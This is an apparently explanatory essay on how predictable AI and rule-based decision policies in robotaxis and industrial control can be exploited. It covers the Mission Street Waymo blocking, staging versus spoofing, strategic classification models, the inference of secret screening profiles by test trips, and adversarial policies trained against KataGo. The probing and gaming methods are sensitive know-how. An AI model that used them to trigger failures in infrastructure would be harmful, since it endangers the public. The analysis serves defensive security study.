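# Predictable AI decision policies as an attack surface in physical infrastructure

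## How can a predictable response be used to attack infrastructure?

Automatic systems drive taxis, control train signals, run chemical plants and balance power grids. Most respond to a given situation in a known way. For example, a driverless car stops for a person in the road, and a protective relay disconnects a power line when the current climbs too high. Engineers wrote many of these responses as fixed rules, while machine learning plays a large part in producing others, especially in driverless cars. Knowing the response in advance lets people check that the system works, but it also lets an adversary trigger the response deliberately, either by faking the situation that calls for it or by actually creating that situation.

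A small case from San Francisco contains all the elements of such an attack. In October 2024, the local public broadcaster KQED reported that two men had blocked a Waymo driverless taxi with a passenger inside. The car was waiting at a red light on Mission Street when one of the men stood in front of it. He left, then came back with the other man, and they demanded the passenger's phone number. She said the encounter lasted a few minutes. After the men moved away, the car did not drive on until she pressed a support button and spoke to Waymo's staff.

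A person really was in front of the car, and the car stayed where it was. As far as the report shows, nobody had touched the car's software or fooled its sensors. A system's *decision policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, whether engineers programmed the rule or a machine learned it from data. The *trigger* is the observed situation that makes the policy produce a particular response, in this case a person standing in the car's path. The *response* was to stay put. A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which an adversary can influence it. On Mission Street, that included the patch of road in front of the car, although people usually associate the term with network connections and passwords.

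### Operational technology and the fail-safe response

Much of the machinery at stake belongs to *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. OT consists mainly of industrial control systems, but *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, also includes fire control and door access systems. The basic arrangement is a loop. A sensor measures a pressure or a voltage. A small industrial computer, the controller, compares the reading with its program and moves a valve or a circuit breaker, and then the sensor measures again. Human operators watch many such loops from a control room and change their settings.

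Engineers who build infrastructure equipment assume that sensors will break and power will fail, so they choose in advance how the equipment should respond. A *fail-safe response* is an action, such as stopping or disconnecting, that a system is designed to take when it detects danger or is unsure. On trains, for example, air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so the train stops if a hose bursts.

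Such designs are based on a comparison of losses. Suppose a plant manager counts a needless shutdown as a loss of 1 and a missed accident as a loss of 1,000. Shutting down is then the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above roughly one in a thousand. This rule is sound when signs of danger arise by chance, but an adversary who wants the shutdown needs to supply only faint evidence of danger, and can do so repeatedly. The manager's figure of 1 may also be too low, because it covers one plant on one ordinary day. A car that stops in a traffic lane may keep its passenger safe but block an ambulance, and a generator that disconnects to avoid damage leaves the rest of the grid to make up the lost power.

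### Breaking in, spoofing and staging

An adversary can cause an unwanted response by breaking into the system, spoofing its inputs or staging a real situation. These methods differ in how much they depend on the decision policy.

An intruder who controls the network or the controller can override the policy by issuing the command directly or rewriting the program, so the policy hardly matters. The intruder still needs to know which equipment the command will move and what will happen as a result.

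*Spoofing* means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that the system treats as real. The computers work as their makers intended, but on bad information. Knowing the policy matters much more here, because an attacker must predict how the system will respond to a false reading to aim for a particular result.

*Staging* means arranging a real situation so that the system responds as the adversary wants, without sending false signals or breaking into the system. The adversary controls nothing inside the system, so the attack depends entirely on the system's policy. Even so, the adversary may need to know very little about that policy. The men on Mission Street only needed to know that a driverless car stops for people in front of it, which anyone who has crossed the road in front of one knows.

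Real incidents can combine these routes. An intruder may alter a measurement inside the network to trigger the plant's own protection, an attack that relies on the policy as heavily as staging does. A printed image that a camera misreads is somewhere between spoofing and staging, because the object is real but the reading is false. The routes are still worth distinguishing because they require different defences. Passwords and separated networks keep intruders out, and comparing several sensors can expose a false signal. Comparing sensors doesn't help against a staged situation, because their readings all agree and are correct.

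### Predictable, transparent, explainable

People discussing automatic decisions often conflate three properties, though real systems can have one without the others. A system is *predictable* if outsiders can foresee its response, *transparent* if its operator or maker discloses the rule, and *explainable* if someone can give reasons for a particular decision.

Predictability, transparency and the ability to justify decisions are separate properties, and a decision-maker can have one without the other two. A neural network that brakes every time a person steps into the road is predictable, even if its maker publishes nothing about it and no engineer can reconstruct why it brakes when it does. An inspectorate that announces it will choose trucks for inspection by drawing lots is transparent, but no driver can foresee the draw, and there is no reason to give for why one truck was chosen over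 another. A dispatcher who settles each case on its merits, with no written rule, may be able to justify every decision afterwards, although nobody outside the control room could have predicted any of them.

CISA and its partners similarly distinguish explainability, which concerns why an AI system made a specific decision, from transparency, which concerns how the system as a whole was developed and works. Their sense of transparency is broader than disclosure of the rule, but an adversary strictly needs only a predictable response, not either of these properties. Keeping the rule secret makes the response unpredictable only to the extent that outsiders cannot learn it by watching the system.

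An AI system can be too unpredictable to certify as safe and still be predictable enough to attack. A safety inspector wants to know what the system will do across the whole range of situations it may meet, but an adversary who wants to stop it needs only one situation in which its response is reliable.

### The case for predictability

Predictable behaviour is useful mostly when no one is attacking. Operators recognise a fault by comparing what a machine does with what it should do, which requires knowing what to expect. The same comparison exposes intruders. CISA and its partners advise operators to establish a known good state and bounds for safe behaviour, then watch for departures from them, whether caused by a worn part, a model that has lost accuracy or tampering. Predictability is therefore partly a security measure, and anyone proposing to give it up has to count that as a loss.

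Testing and accident investigation also depend on predictability. A passed test is good evidence of later behavior only if the system will still respond the same way to the same situation. If responses vary, testers need many runs to learn how often a bad one occurs. Investigators can replay recorded inputs through the software, but the replay establishes what happened only if the policy gives the same output for the same input.

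People and machines nearby also rely on predictable responses. A cyclist who can tell that a car is about to yield can plan around it. On a power grid, engineers set protective devices so that the one nearest a fault disconnects first and the others wait, which works only if each device behaves as its neighbours' settings assume. The predictable response that the two men exploited on Mission Street also protects a child who runs into the road. Waymo could not remove it without affecting that protection, unless the car could tell the two situations apart.

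Waymo told KQED that situations like the one on Mission Street were "exceedingly rare" compared with about 100,000 rides a week, but it gave no count of incidents to support this. Even so, a benefit on every ride can outweigh a harm on very few, provided that the harm stays small and rare.

How far the argument applies depends on who needs to predict the system's behaviour. On a public road, everyone does, including adversaries, and no one can tell pedestrians how a vehicle will respond without also informing the two men. A chemical plant's staff, maintainers and regulator need to predict what its shutdown logic will do. Its neighbours do not have to coordinate with that logic from minute to minute, so the case for letting anyone else predict it is much weaker.

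### What the guidance and the rules require

Agencies from seven countries jointly produced the December 2025 guidance, which is voluntary. CISA and its partners say operators should explore interpretable models where possible, but they consider it an open question whether current explainability techniques are adequate for OT. They are firmer that operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI system updates control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points at which a person can step in.

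The agencies also want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, and they tell operators to set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can fabricate plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

This is sensible advice about unreliable machines, but it moves the attack surface as well as shrinking it, because a fallback is also a fail-safe response with a trigger. If an adversary can push the AI system's outputs past the threshold, control passes to an older and simpler policy, which may be easier to predict. CISA and its partners tell operators to include adversarial inputs (inputs designed to mislead a model) in their threat models. Operators should apply that advice to the switch between systems too.

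The main texts for road vehicles are new. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object, so the likely date is late January 2027.

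The UN rules address predictable behaviour less directly than one might expect. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft that preceded adoption, quotes requirements that the system's driving not cause a collision, that it detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and that it aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. These requirements concern outcomes and do not mention predictability. The draft also required a system to record safety-related data, which helps investigators.

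European Commission guidance on approving automated vehicles by exemption requires "predictable and careful behaviour". In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes that self-driving vehicles "behave in a predictable manner", which includes behaving in a way that other road users understand. The department left explainability and cyber resilience out of the principles, to deal with them elsewhere. A regulator can therefore require predictability without requiring explainability, and can address security in a separate document.

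The UN standard may imply the same duty. The Department for Transport quotes Regulation No. 185 as requiring safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver", and respondents to the department's earlier call for evidence listed predictable driving as one characteristic of such a driver.

The stop on Mission Street is in tension with another UN provision, since the draft regulation had a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a British proposal to clarify that ordinary conduct, such as waiting at an unprotected turn, does not breach that paragraph. A car that stays stopped for as long as someone chooses to stand in front of it avoids a collision but holds up traffic. The fallback can also hold up traffic. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide to the rules, describes a "Mitigated Risk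 Condition", a safe and controlled state that a vehicle must reach by itself if the person who should take over does not respond.

### Learned policies and fixed rules in 2026

Robotaxis are the clearest case of AI making such decisions, which they do many times a minute without a human driver. OT uses AI more conservatively. CISA and its partners list predictive machine-learning models mainly in a plant's operational layers, where they detect equipment faults early, forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing or maintaining a known safe state. Language models typically stay on the business side, where they work on data exported from the plant. The agencies' survey combines established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

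Most of the responses that shut a plant down or open a breaker are still rules that engineers wrote. Many run as ladder logic, a standard way of programming industrial controllers, or in safety instrumented systems, separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state. An adversary can also exploit AI that only advises if operators routinely accept its recommendations, because anyone who can manipulate those recommendations can then influence how the plant is run. The agencies warn of this kind of overreliance.

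Much of the evidence on triggered responses therefore comes from fixed rules. It is still good evidence of what an adversary gains from a foreseeable response, since that depends on the response and its consequences. In the Mission Street case, the stop would have had the same effect whether Waymo's engineers coded it or trained it. If a developer rewards caution in training, the learned policy will prefer a needless stop to a missed danger, just as a programmed one would. Copies of the same software also tend to share triggers, so a trigger discovered on one car is likely to work on the rest of the fleet.

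The evidence is weaker on how hard it is to predict a learned response. A fixed rule often has a threshold written in a manual or standard, but outsiders have to find a learned policy's triggers by trial and error, and their findings may no longer hold after an update. Engineers also usually build randomness into language models, as CISA and its partners note, so that the same input does not always give the same output. However, a learned policy may have triggers that no engineer chose, so its developer may be unable to list every condition under which it will shut the plant down, as the writer of a fixed rule can, and may discover one only when someone exploits it.

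## What happens when a decision rule is published and people can game it?

Most of the theory about predictable decisions concerns loans, school admissions and hiring rather than power grids. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules applied to people who change their observable features to get a better outcome. It offers a way to calculate whether publishing a rule does more harm than hiding it, a question operators tend to settle by instinct. Several of its results favour publishing, but whether they hold for a train or a chemical plant depends on who is trying to influence the decision and why.

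### The model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. It starts from a finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would soon predict very little.

In the model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects any set of features x. Each person then changes their features from their true values x to the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. The decision-maker applies f to x′ and counts an error if the result differs from the correct answer for the original x. Changing the features does not change the correct answer, just as buying books does not make a child a better student.

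Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after observing it. Going first is an advantage for a decision-maker that knows what people will see and how hard each change is for them (their *cost function*), because it can predict their responses and choose a rule that allows for them. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a rule whose accuracy is as close as desired to the best possible for a broad class of cost functions. They proved that for cost functions in general, even a good approximation is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and they had somewhat misjudged the spammers' cost function.

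Hardt and colleagues called keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution", because details may leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its outcomes.

### A cutoff on a scale from 1 to 100

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Everyone has a score from 1 to 100, and people who score 50 or more are qualified. Each point a person adds to their score reduces their utility by one third, lowering the score has no effect on utility, and acceptance adds 1. A person will therefore raise their score by one or two points to be accepted, but not by three, because the lost utility would equal the gain from acceptance. To keep the counting simple, suppose one person has each score.

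If the decision-maker publishes a cutoff of 50, the people at 48 and 49 climb to it and the rule wrongly accepts both. A cutoff of 52 eliminates these errors, because the person at 49 would have to climb three steps and stays put. But the people at 50 and 51, who were already qualified, now have to climb to 52 to be accepted. This takes them 2/3 and 1/3 of a unit of effort, for a total of 1.

Braverman and Garg call this effort by qualified people the *cost of strategy*, and they define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus that cost. They prove that for any cost function like this one, where moving down is free and a direct move never costs more than the same move in stages, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to move.

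On the 1-to-100 scale, such a rule has to be random, accepting people at 48, 49, 50 and 51 with probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each step up raises the chance of acceptance by one third and costs one third, so nobody gains by moving up. The rule has a one-third chance of accepting the unqualified person at 49 and a one-third chance of rejecting the qualified person at 50, for an expected error of 2/3.

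| Published rule | Expected errors | Effort by qualified people | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cutoff of 51 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 1/3 |
| Cutoff of 52 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random between 48 and 51 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

No rule has a total loss below 2/3. For nobody to have a reason to move, the chance of acceptance at 50 can exceed the chance at 49 by at most 1/3. The chance of wrongly accepting the person at 49 and the chance of wrongly rejecting the person at 50 therefore add up to at least 2/3.

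Braverman and Garg also prove that the best achievable result gets worse as gaming gets easier. If a step takes an effort of one tenth instead of one third, the best random rule has to rise gradually over ten scores, and its total loss is 2.5. The best cutoff is then 59, which makes qualified people expend an effort of 4.5.

The cutoff of 52 is more accurate than the random rule. But a random rule can be more accurate when the cutoff can't be set any higher. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, there are only two scores, each held by half the population, and moving up costs 0.5. Any fixed rule ends up treating everyone alike, so it is right half the time. A rule that accepts everyone at the upper score, and each person at the lower score with probability one half, gives nobody a reason to move and is right 75% of the time.

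A decision-maker who uses a random rule will be tempted to abandon it. Since nobody on the 1-to-100 scale has moved, the decision-maker sees true scores and could apply a plain cutoff of 50 without error. If people expect that, those at 48 and 49 will climb after all, and the random rule will have achieved nothing. Braverman and Garg prove that the same temptation exists for every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. The cutoff of 52 is stable because it makes no errors once people have moved, so the decision-maker gains nothing by departing from it.

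A random rule therefore works only if the decision-maker can commit to it. This may be easier for a machine than for an admissions office, since software applies the programmed odds every time, although its owner can still change it. Braverman and Garg also point out that such rules may be illegal where the law requires identical outcomes for identical applicants.

### The price of opacity

Whether hiding the rule would avoid these costs depends on what people do when they cannot see it, and researchers have made opposite assumptions about that.

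Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, assume that people report honestly when they cannot see the algorithm. Their *price of transparency* is the designer's cost when the algorithm is public, divided by the cost when it is hidden. They calculate it for a case where each person wants the designer's estimate to differ from the true value by some bias, and both the true value and the bias are normally distributed. Because they assume nobody games a hidden algorithm, the ratio cannot fall below 1, so publishing it can never help the designer.

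Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assume instead that people guess the hidden rule from decisions they have seen, then act on the guess. Their *price of opacity* is the extra error that a decision-maker suffers by hiding a rule instead of publishing it:

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

f is the rule in use, g is people's guess at it, and err(f, g) is the share of people f misclassifies after they have moved in response to g. The price can be negative, in which case hiding the rule helps.

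The answer depends largely on which of these assumptions is used. Outsiders learn many hidden rules by watching them work, so Ghalme and colleagues' assumption is usually more realistic. Surprisingly, it also implies that an almost correct guess can still do a lot of damage.

Suppose the decision-maker hides the cutoff of 52 from the earlier example, and people guess 51. The guess is wrong about only one score in 100. But the person at 50 raises their score only to 51, the person at 51 sees no need to raise theirs, and the rule rejects them both. With one person at each score, the price of opacity is two errors in 100. If there were a thousand people at 50 and ten at 51, a guess that was wrong about only those ten would cause 1,010 wrongful rejections.

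Errors grow this way because gaming gathers people at the boundary. People who game the rule change only as much as they think they need to, so they stop exactly where they believe the cutoff is, and a small mistake about its position affects all of them at once. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the number of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the number the published rule would misclassify.

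They tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The lender used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which accounts for gaming, and judged requests on six features, including available credit and use of bank cards. Each simulated applicant saw a sample of the lender's decisions, inferred a rule from them and adjusted their features to suit it. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions.

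Some applicants did worse than if they had done nothing. Ghalme and colleagues traced one such case through Prosper's social network. The borrower would have been approved on her true features, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was denied the loan.

The experiment used real requests and a real social network, but it simulated the gaming. It also used Prosper's own risk grades as the correct answers, rather than records of who repaid. It is good evidence that the effect can be large when people behave as the model assumes, but it does not show how borrowers actually behave.

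Hiding the rule can also help. Suppose a published cutoff of 50 wrongly accepts two people. If the decision-maker hides the cutoff and people guess 49, those at 47 and 48 climb to 49, the person at 49 stays put, and the rule correctly rejects all three. The price of opacity is then minus two errors in 100. Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price of opacity in simulated data drawn from two overlapping groups, and it stayed negative even when people had many decisions to learn from.

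Hiding a given rule can only add rejections, because anyone who passes after guessing the rule wrong would also have passed knowing it. The decision-maker loses if most of the added rejections fall on qualified people, and gains if most fall on unqualified ones.

### Hidden rules that keep changing

Many decision-makers revise their rules over time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges people one at a time and learns from its mistakes. In this model, people cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as university applicants might go by cutoffs from earlier years.

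In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by an amount that depends on how long people remember past rules and how easily they can imitate one another. If people give each rule 90% as much weight as the one that followed it, memory alone can multiply mistakes by something on the order of ten. Imitation can multiply them by the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same set of features. Shao and colleagues show that each effect is unavoidable in some cases, and they give a method that multiplies mistakes by no more than roughly the product of the two factors.

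Imitation limits what the decision-maker can learn from a rejection. When the rule is published, the people it rejects had no way to pass and so no reason to change their features, and the decision-maker sees their true features. Under a hidden rule, some people change their features and are rejected anyway, so the decision-maker cannot tell what a rejected person's features originally were. Long memories add to the problem because people keep responding to old rules after the decision-maker has corrected them.

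These are worst-case bounds, and they rest on the strong assumptions that the decision-maker never randomises and that at least one of its available rules would make no mistakes once everyone had responded to it.

### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also disclose true but incomplete information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) considers people who already have beliefs about the rule, and a decision-maker that may narrow the set of possible rules as long as it does not exclude the real one.

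In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Raising a score takes effort equal to the increase, and passing is worth an effort of 1. The best published cutoff is 2, the top of the scale, but everyone above 1 finds it worthwhile to reach it, so the rule classifies only 55% of people correctly. Accuracy rises to 100% if the cutoff stays at 2 but people believe it is 1.8 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, and the decision-maker confirms only that it is one of the two. Unqualified people may then find it worthwhile to reach 1.8 but not 2, so the rule rejects them, while qualified people are close enough to 2 to move there and pass.

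This is a weaker case for partial disclosure than it seems, because the announcement tells people nothing they did not already believe. The whole gain comes from leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected, and it would probably shrink once people noticed that nobody passes at 1.8. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is computationally intractable in general, although they solve the problem for some simple sets of beliefs.

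*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes no such beliefs. The decision-maker publishes a list of possible rules that includes the real one, and people are cautious, changing their features only if the new ones would satisfy every rule on the list. Hikri and Rosenfeld compare this to a firm announcing that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A candidate who is strong in only one has to prepare for both, and may decide it is not worth the effort.

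In a test on artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with full disclosure, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. In a second test, on employment data with simulated gaming, accuracy rose as Hikri and Rosenfeld allowed more vagueness, then levelled off. Vagueness helped only when they had designed the rule for it. When they trained a rule for full publication and made it vaguer afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance.

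One of their results applies directly to machines that act at a threshold, such as protective relays. If people know everything about the rule except the exact cutoff, their uncertainty has the same effect as making each move harder. It can discourage some gaming, but it cannot raise accuracy above the best that a rule could achieve if nobody gamed it. The larger gains in the artificial test came from withholding how the rule weighed different features, which isn't possible for a device that measures only a single current or pressure.

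Decision-makers may also have their own reasons for warning that people will game a published rule. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that such warnings can conceal bias or inefficiency. It concludes that the scope for justified secrecy is much narrower than people commonly assume, once regulators can ask for different degrees of disclosure in different cases.

### Drivers who can read the dispatch rule

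An EU directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, requires ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers the main parameters of their automated decisions. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each following the advice of a language model that tried to maximise that driver's income. They then disclosed the platform's rule for sending idle drivers to other parts of the city.

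When the platform disclosed its policy, drivers became more cooperative, declining about 25% of its offers instead of about 80%. Disclosure cut the platform's profit by 3.7% under a policy that sent drivers wherever requests had just gone unserved, but did not reduce it under one that planned ahead from a demand forecast. These results come from a simulation in which the AI advisers had no memory and so could not learn to collude. Still, they fit the theory, since drivers who know why they are being sent somewhere can see when going there is also in their own interest.

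Wang and Fielbaum also cite research on drivers who logged off together to trigger surge pricing. This is staging in the strict sense, because the shortage of drivers was real and the pricing system responded to it as designed. But the drivers wanted higher fares and had good reason to keep the platform running.

### From applicants to saboteurs

In the theory of strategic classification, people want a good outcome for themselves, and the qualified ones want the same decision as the decision-maker. Publishing a rule can help because it shows them how to get that decision. Infrastructure differs because a saboteur wants the system to fail, so no correct decision would satisfy both sides.

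To adapt the model to this case, we can treat a plant shutdown as "acceptance" and the strength of the signs of danger as the score. The "qualified" cases are then real dangers, which score 50 or above, and saboteurs try to make harmless situations that score below 50 look or become worse. The important difference from the original model is that real dangers do not respond to the rule. The temperature of a failing bearing, for example, does not depend on where the threshold is set.

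The main argument for publishing a rule fails when only saboteurs adapt to it. Hiding the rule only adds rejections, and each added rejection is then a failed attack. The price of opacity therefore cannot be positive. It is zero if the saboteur guesses the rule correctly and can be negative otherwise. Ghalme and colleagues' case for transparency still applies where legitimate users also adapt, as cyclists and grid engineers do. The calculation also leaves out what an operator loses when outsiders cannot check the rule.

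Raising the cutoff also works badly. The cutoff of 52 worked for applicants because qualified people at 50 and 51 could raise their scores to meet it, but real dangers at those scores stay where they are. Suppose the plant manager again loses 1 for a needless shutdown and 1,000 for a missed danger. Suppose also that there is one real danger at each score from 50 up and one harmless situation at each score below 50, which a saboteur can push upward. A cutoff of 50 causes two needless shutdowns, for a loss of 2. A cutoff of 52 prevents both but misses the dangers at 50 and 51, for a loss of 2,000. Even the random rule that did best for applicants has an expected loss of about 334, nearly all of it from the one-third chance of ignoring the danger at 50.

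The manager could instead randomise only at harmless readings, always shutting down at 50 or above and doing so with probability 2/3 at 49, 1/3 at 48 and 0 below that. Saboteurs then gain nothing by pushing, the plant still shuts down for every real danger, and the expected number of needless shutdowns falls from two to one. However, even without saboteurs, the random rule would cause one needless shutdown on average, while a plain cutoff of 50 would cause none.

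The size of the random zone needed also depends on how much the saboteur wants the shutdown. The calculation sets this value at 1, the same as the value of acceptance to an applicant. For a saboteur who values the shutdown ten times as much, each step is in effect ten times easier to justify, and the random zone must extend much further down the scale to remove the incentive. An operator rarely knows either figure, whereas a lender can at least estimate what a loan is worth to an applicant.

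Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, model self-interested and hostile parties together. An adversary chooses who arrives next, and each arrival then games the rule for their own benefit. The decision-maker announces the probability of each rule, then draws one at random. If it keeps the drawn rule secret until the person has acted, the adversary can force it to keep making more mistakes than the best fixed rule would, at a steady rate. If it reveals the rule after the adversary has chosen the person but before that person acts, its excess mistakes per arrival shrink towards zero.

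Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the parties' interests. Self-interested people respond to a known rule in ways the decision-maker can predict and use, so revealing the draw to them helps. An adversary would use the same knowledge to do harm, so the decision-maker does better to hide it. Their adversary is a mathematical device for producing the worst possible sequence of people, not a model of someone attacking a plant, but the same reasoning applies to a real attacker. An operator facing a saboteur can publish the odds of a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as long as the saboteur learns the actual choice too late to respond. Random security patrols rely on the same principle.

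Revealing the draw does not always help with self-interested people, though. The random rule on the 1-to-100 scale is equivalent to drawing a cutoff of 49, 50 or 51 with equal probability. If the decision-maker announced which cutoff it had drawn, people would move up to it as usual, and the expected number of errors would rise from 2/3 to 2. The benefit that Ahmadi and colleagues found applies to a decision-maker that is still learning which rule is best. Some of their methods occasionally accept everyone, so nobody has a reason to move and the decision-maker sees people's true features. The equivalent for a plant would be to shut down occasionally, regardless of its sensor readings.

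The results on changing and partly disclosed rules need similar care. Shao and colleagues' warning about hidden rules concerns a decision-maker that learns from each case. A robotaxi company that updates its software often is closer to that description than a plant whose settings stay the same for years. Hikri and Rosenfeld's applicants act only when success is certain, and vagueness works by removing that certainty. But a saboteur who loses little by failing does not need certainty and can try again.

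Staging is a more basic problem for strategic classification, which measures error against a person's original features and assumes that the displayed ones conceal them. That is true of spoofing, but in a staged situation the displayed features are real. A car's sensors may be unable to distinguish the men on Mission Street from pedestrians who have stopped for an innocent reason. Braverman and Garg note that no fixed rule can separate two groups whose members can freely take on each other's features. A random rule sometimes can, but a car that used one here would have to drive on some of the time with a person standing in front of it.

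## Can a decision policy be kept secret?

Hiding a decision policy from saboteurs helps only until they figure it out. How long that takes depends on what outsiders can learn by watching the system, testing it or obtaining a copy, and on how much money, effort and risk each attempt involves.

The simplest policy to keep secret is a single cutoff on a scale from 1 to 100. If an outsider can present any score and see whether the system responds, each test can halve the remaining range, so seven tests are always enough to find the cutoff. Noticing the tests therefore protects a secret this small better than guarding the number does. If the operator has a 10% chance of noticing each test, all seven go unnoticed 48% of the time. If the chance is 30%, that falls to 8%.

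### The airport screening argument

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS). It scored passengers' data against a secret profile and flagged the highest scorers on each flight, plus a few passengers chosen at random, for extra checks. The government said it withheld the details because criminals could otherwise easily defeat the system.

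Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that this secrecy achieved little, because passengers can tell the system has flagged them when staff unpack their bags, question them or send them to a separate line. A terrorist group could therefore send members on harmless trips and learn which of them the profile ignores, without needing to know what is in the profile.

Their model compares two ways of using the same staff, who can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and a standard check 25% of the time, figures they chose arbitrarily. If staff pick the whole 8% at random, the chance of catching the attacker is

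0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

If the profile picks 6% and chance picks only 2%, an attacker whom the profile never flags faces

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

The gap is three percentage points, although the paper gives it as four. The loss is much larger when compared with a profile nobody has tested, which in the same model would catch 51% of attackers if it flagged half of them. Profiling beats random selection as long as it flags more than 6% of attackers, and attackers can use the harmless trips to push the share flagged below that.

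Chakrabarti and Strauss then simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of assumed score distribution and number of trips. Once a member had made four trips without being flagged, profiling did worse than random selection. After six, the profile was useless for identifying the attacker. Making the profile more accurate barely changed these numbers.

The argument holds only if the group has varied members, patience and money, and if the profile rates each person the same way on every trip. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought the profile changed rarely, because the Department of Justice reviewed it only periodically. They also assumed that the authorities would not arrest anyone for a harmless trip.

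Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, objected that real groups are not arbitrarily large, and that intelligence services may connect their members, so that flagging one makes flagging the others more likely. They also pointed out that a test trip can deter an attacker. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of a thorough search, which catches 85% of attackers, while the standard check catches 20%. The attacker gives up if the chance of success is below 25%. Without a test trip, the attacker goes ahead and succeeds 41% of the time (0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%). With one, the attacker learns 60% of the time that the profile has flagged them and gives up, so the overall chance of success falls to 32% (0.4 × 80%).

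This objection narrows the original argument without refuting it. The whole reduction depends on attackers being willing to give up, and a large group will still find a member the profile doesn't flag if it rates each member independently. Deterrence is probably weaker for many attacks on infrastructure, where attackers risk little if they fail. The two men on Mission Street risked far less than a hijacker does. Testing can also do harm in itself, because finding out that a driverless car will stop involves stopping it.

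Despite their disagreement, both papers favour better checks on everyone. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculated that if the standard check caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, random selection would catch 42.8% overall. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, improving the standard check raises the catch rate by about the same amount, as long as the thorough search improves with it. An equal gain in the profile's accuracy raises the catch rate by less, because it only moves people from one imperfect search to another. The profiling system flagged six of the nineteen hijackers on 11 September 2001, but all six boarded. The extra scrutiny did not cover box cutters, which the rules then allowed.

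Outsiders have also found quicker ways to learn about airport security. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* (2012) discusses a warning that the bar code on a boarding pass revealed whether its holder would get a full or a limited check. Random selection doesn't protect anyone if travellers can read the result before leaving home. In research publicised by UC San Diego, computer scientists bought a government-surplus body scanner on eBay and tested it in a laboratory. They concluded that secret evaluation had not produced a machine able to resist attackers who study it and adapt. Airports had stopped using that model in 2013 because of privacy concerns, but jails and courthouses were acquiring the machines.

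### Opponents trained against a fixed policy

A learned policy contains far more information than a single cutoff. To test whether this makes it much harder to work out, researchers have trained *adversarial policies*, strategies designed to make one particular opponent perform badly. The best-known experiments used the board game Go, in which the strongest programs play far better than any human.

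Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position, without limit, but had no access to its weights. It could make only legal moves, and KataGo received the true position but responded badly to it, so the attack closely parallels staging.

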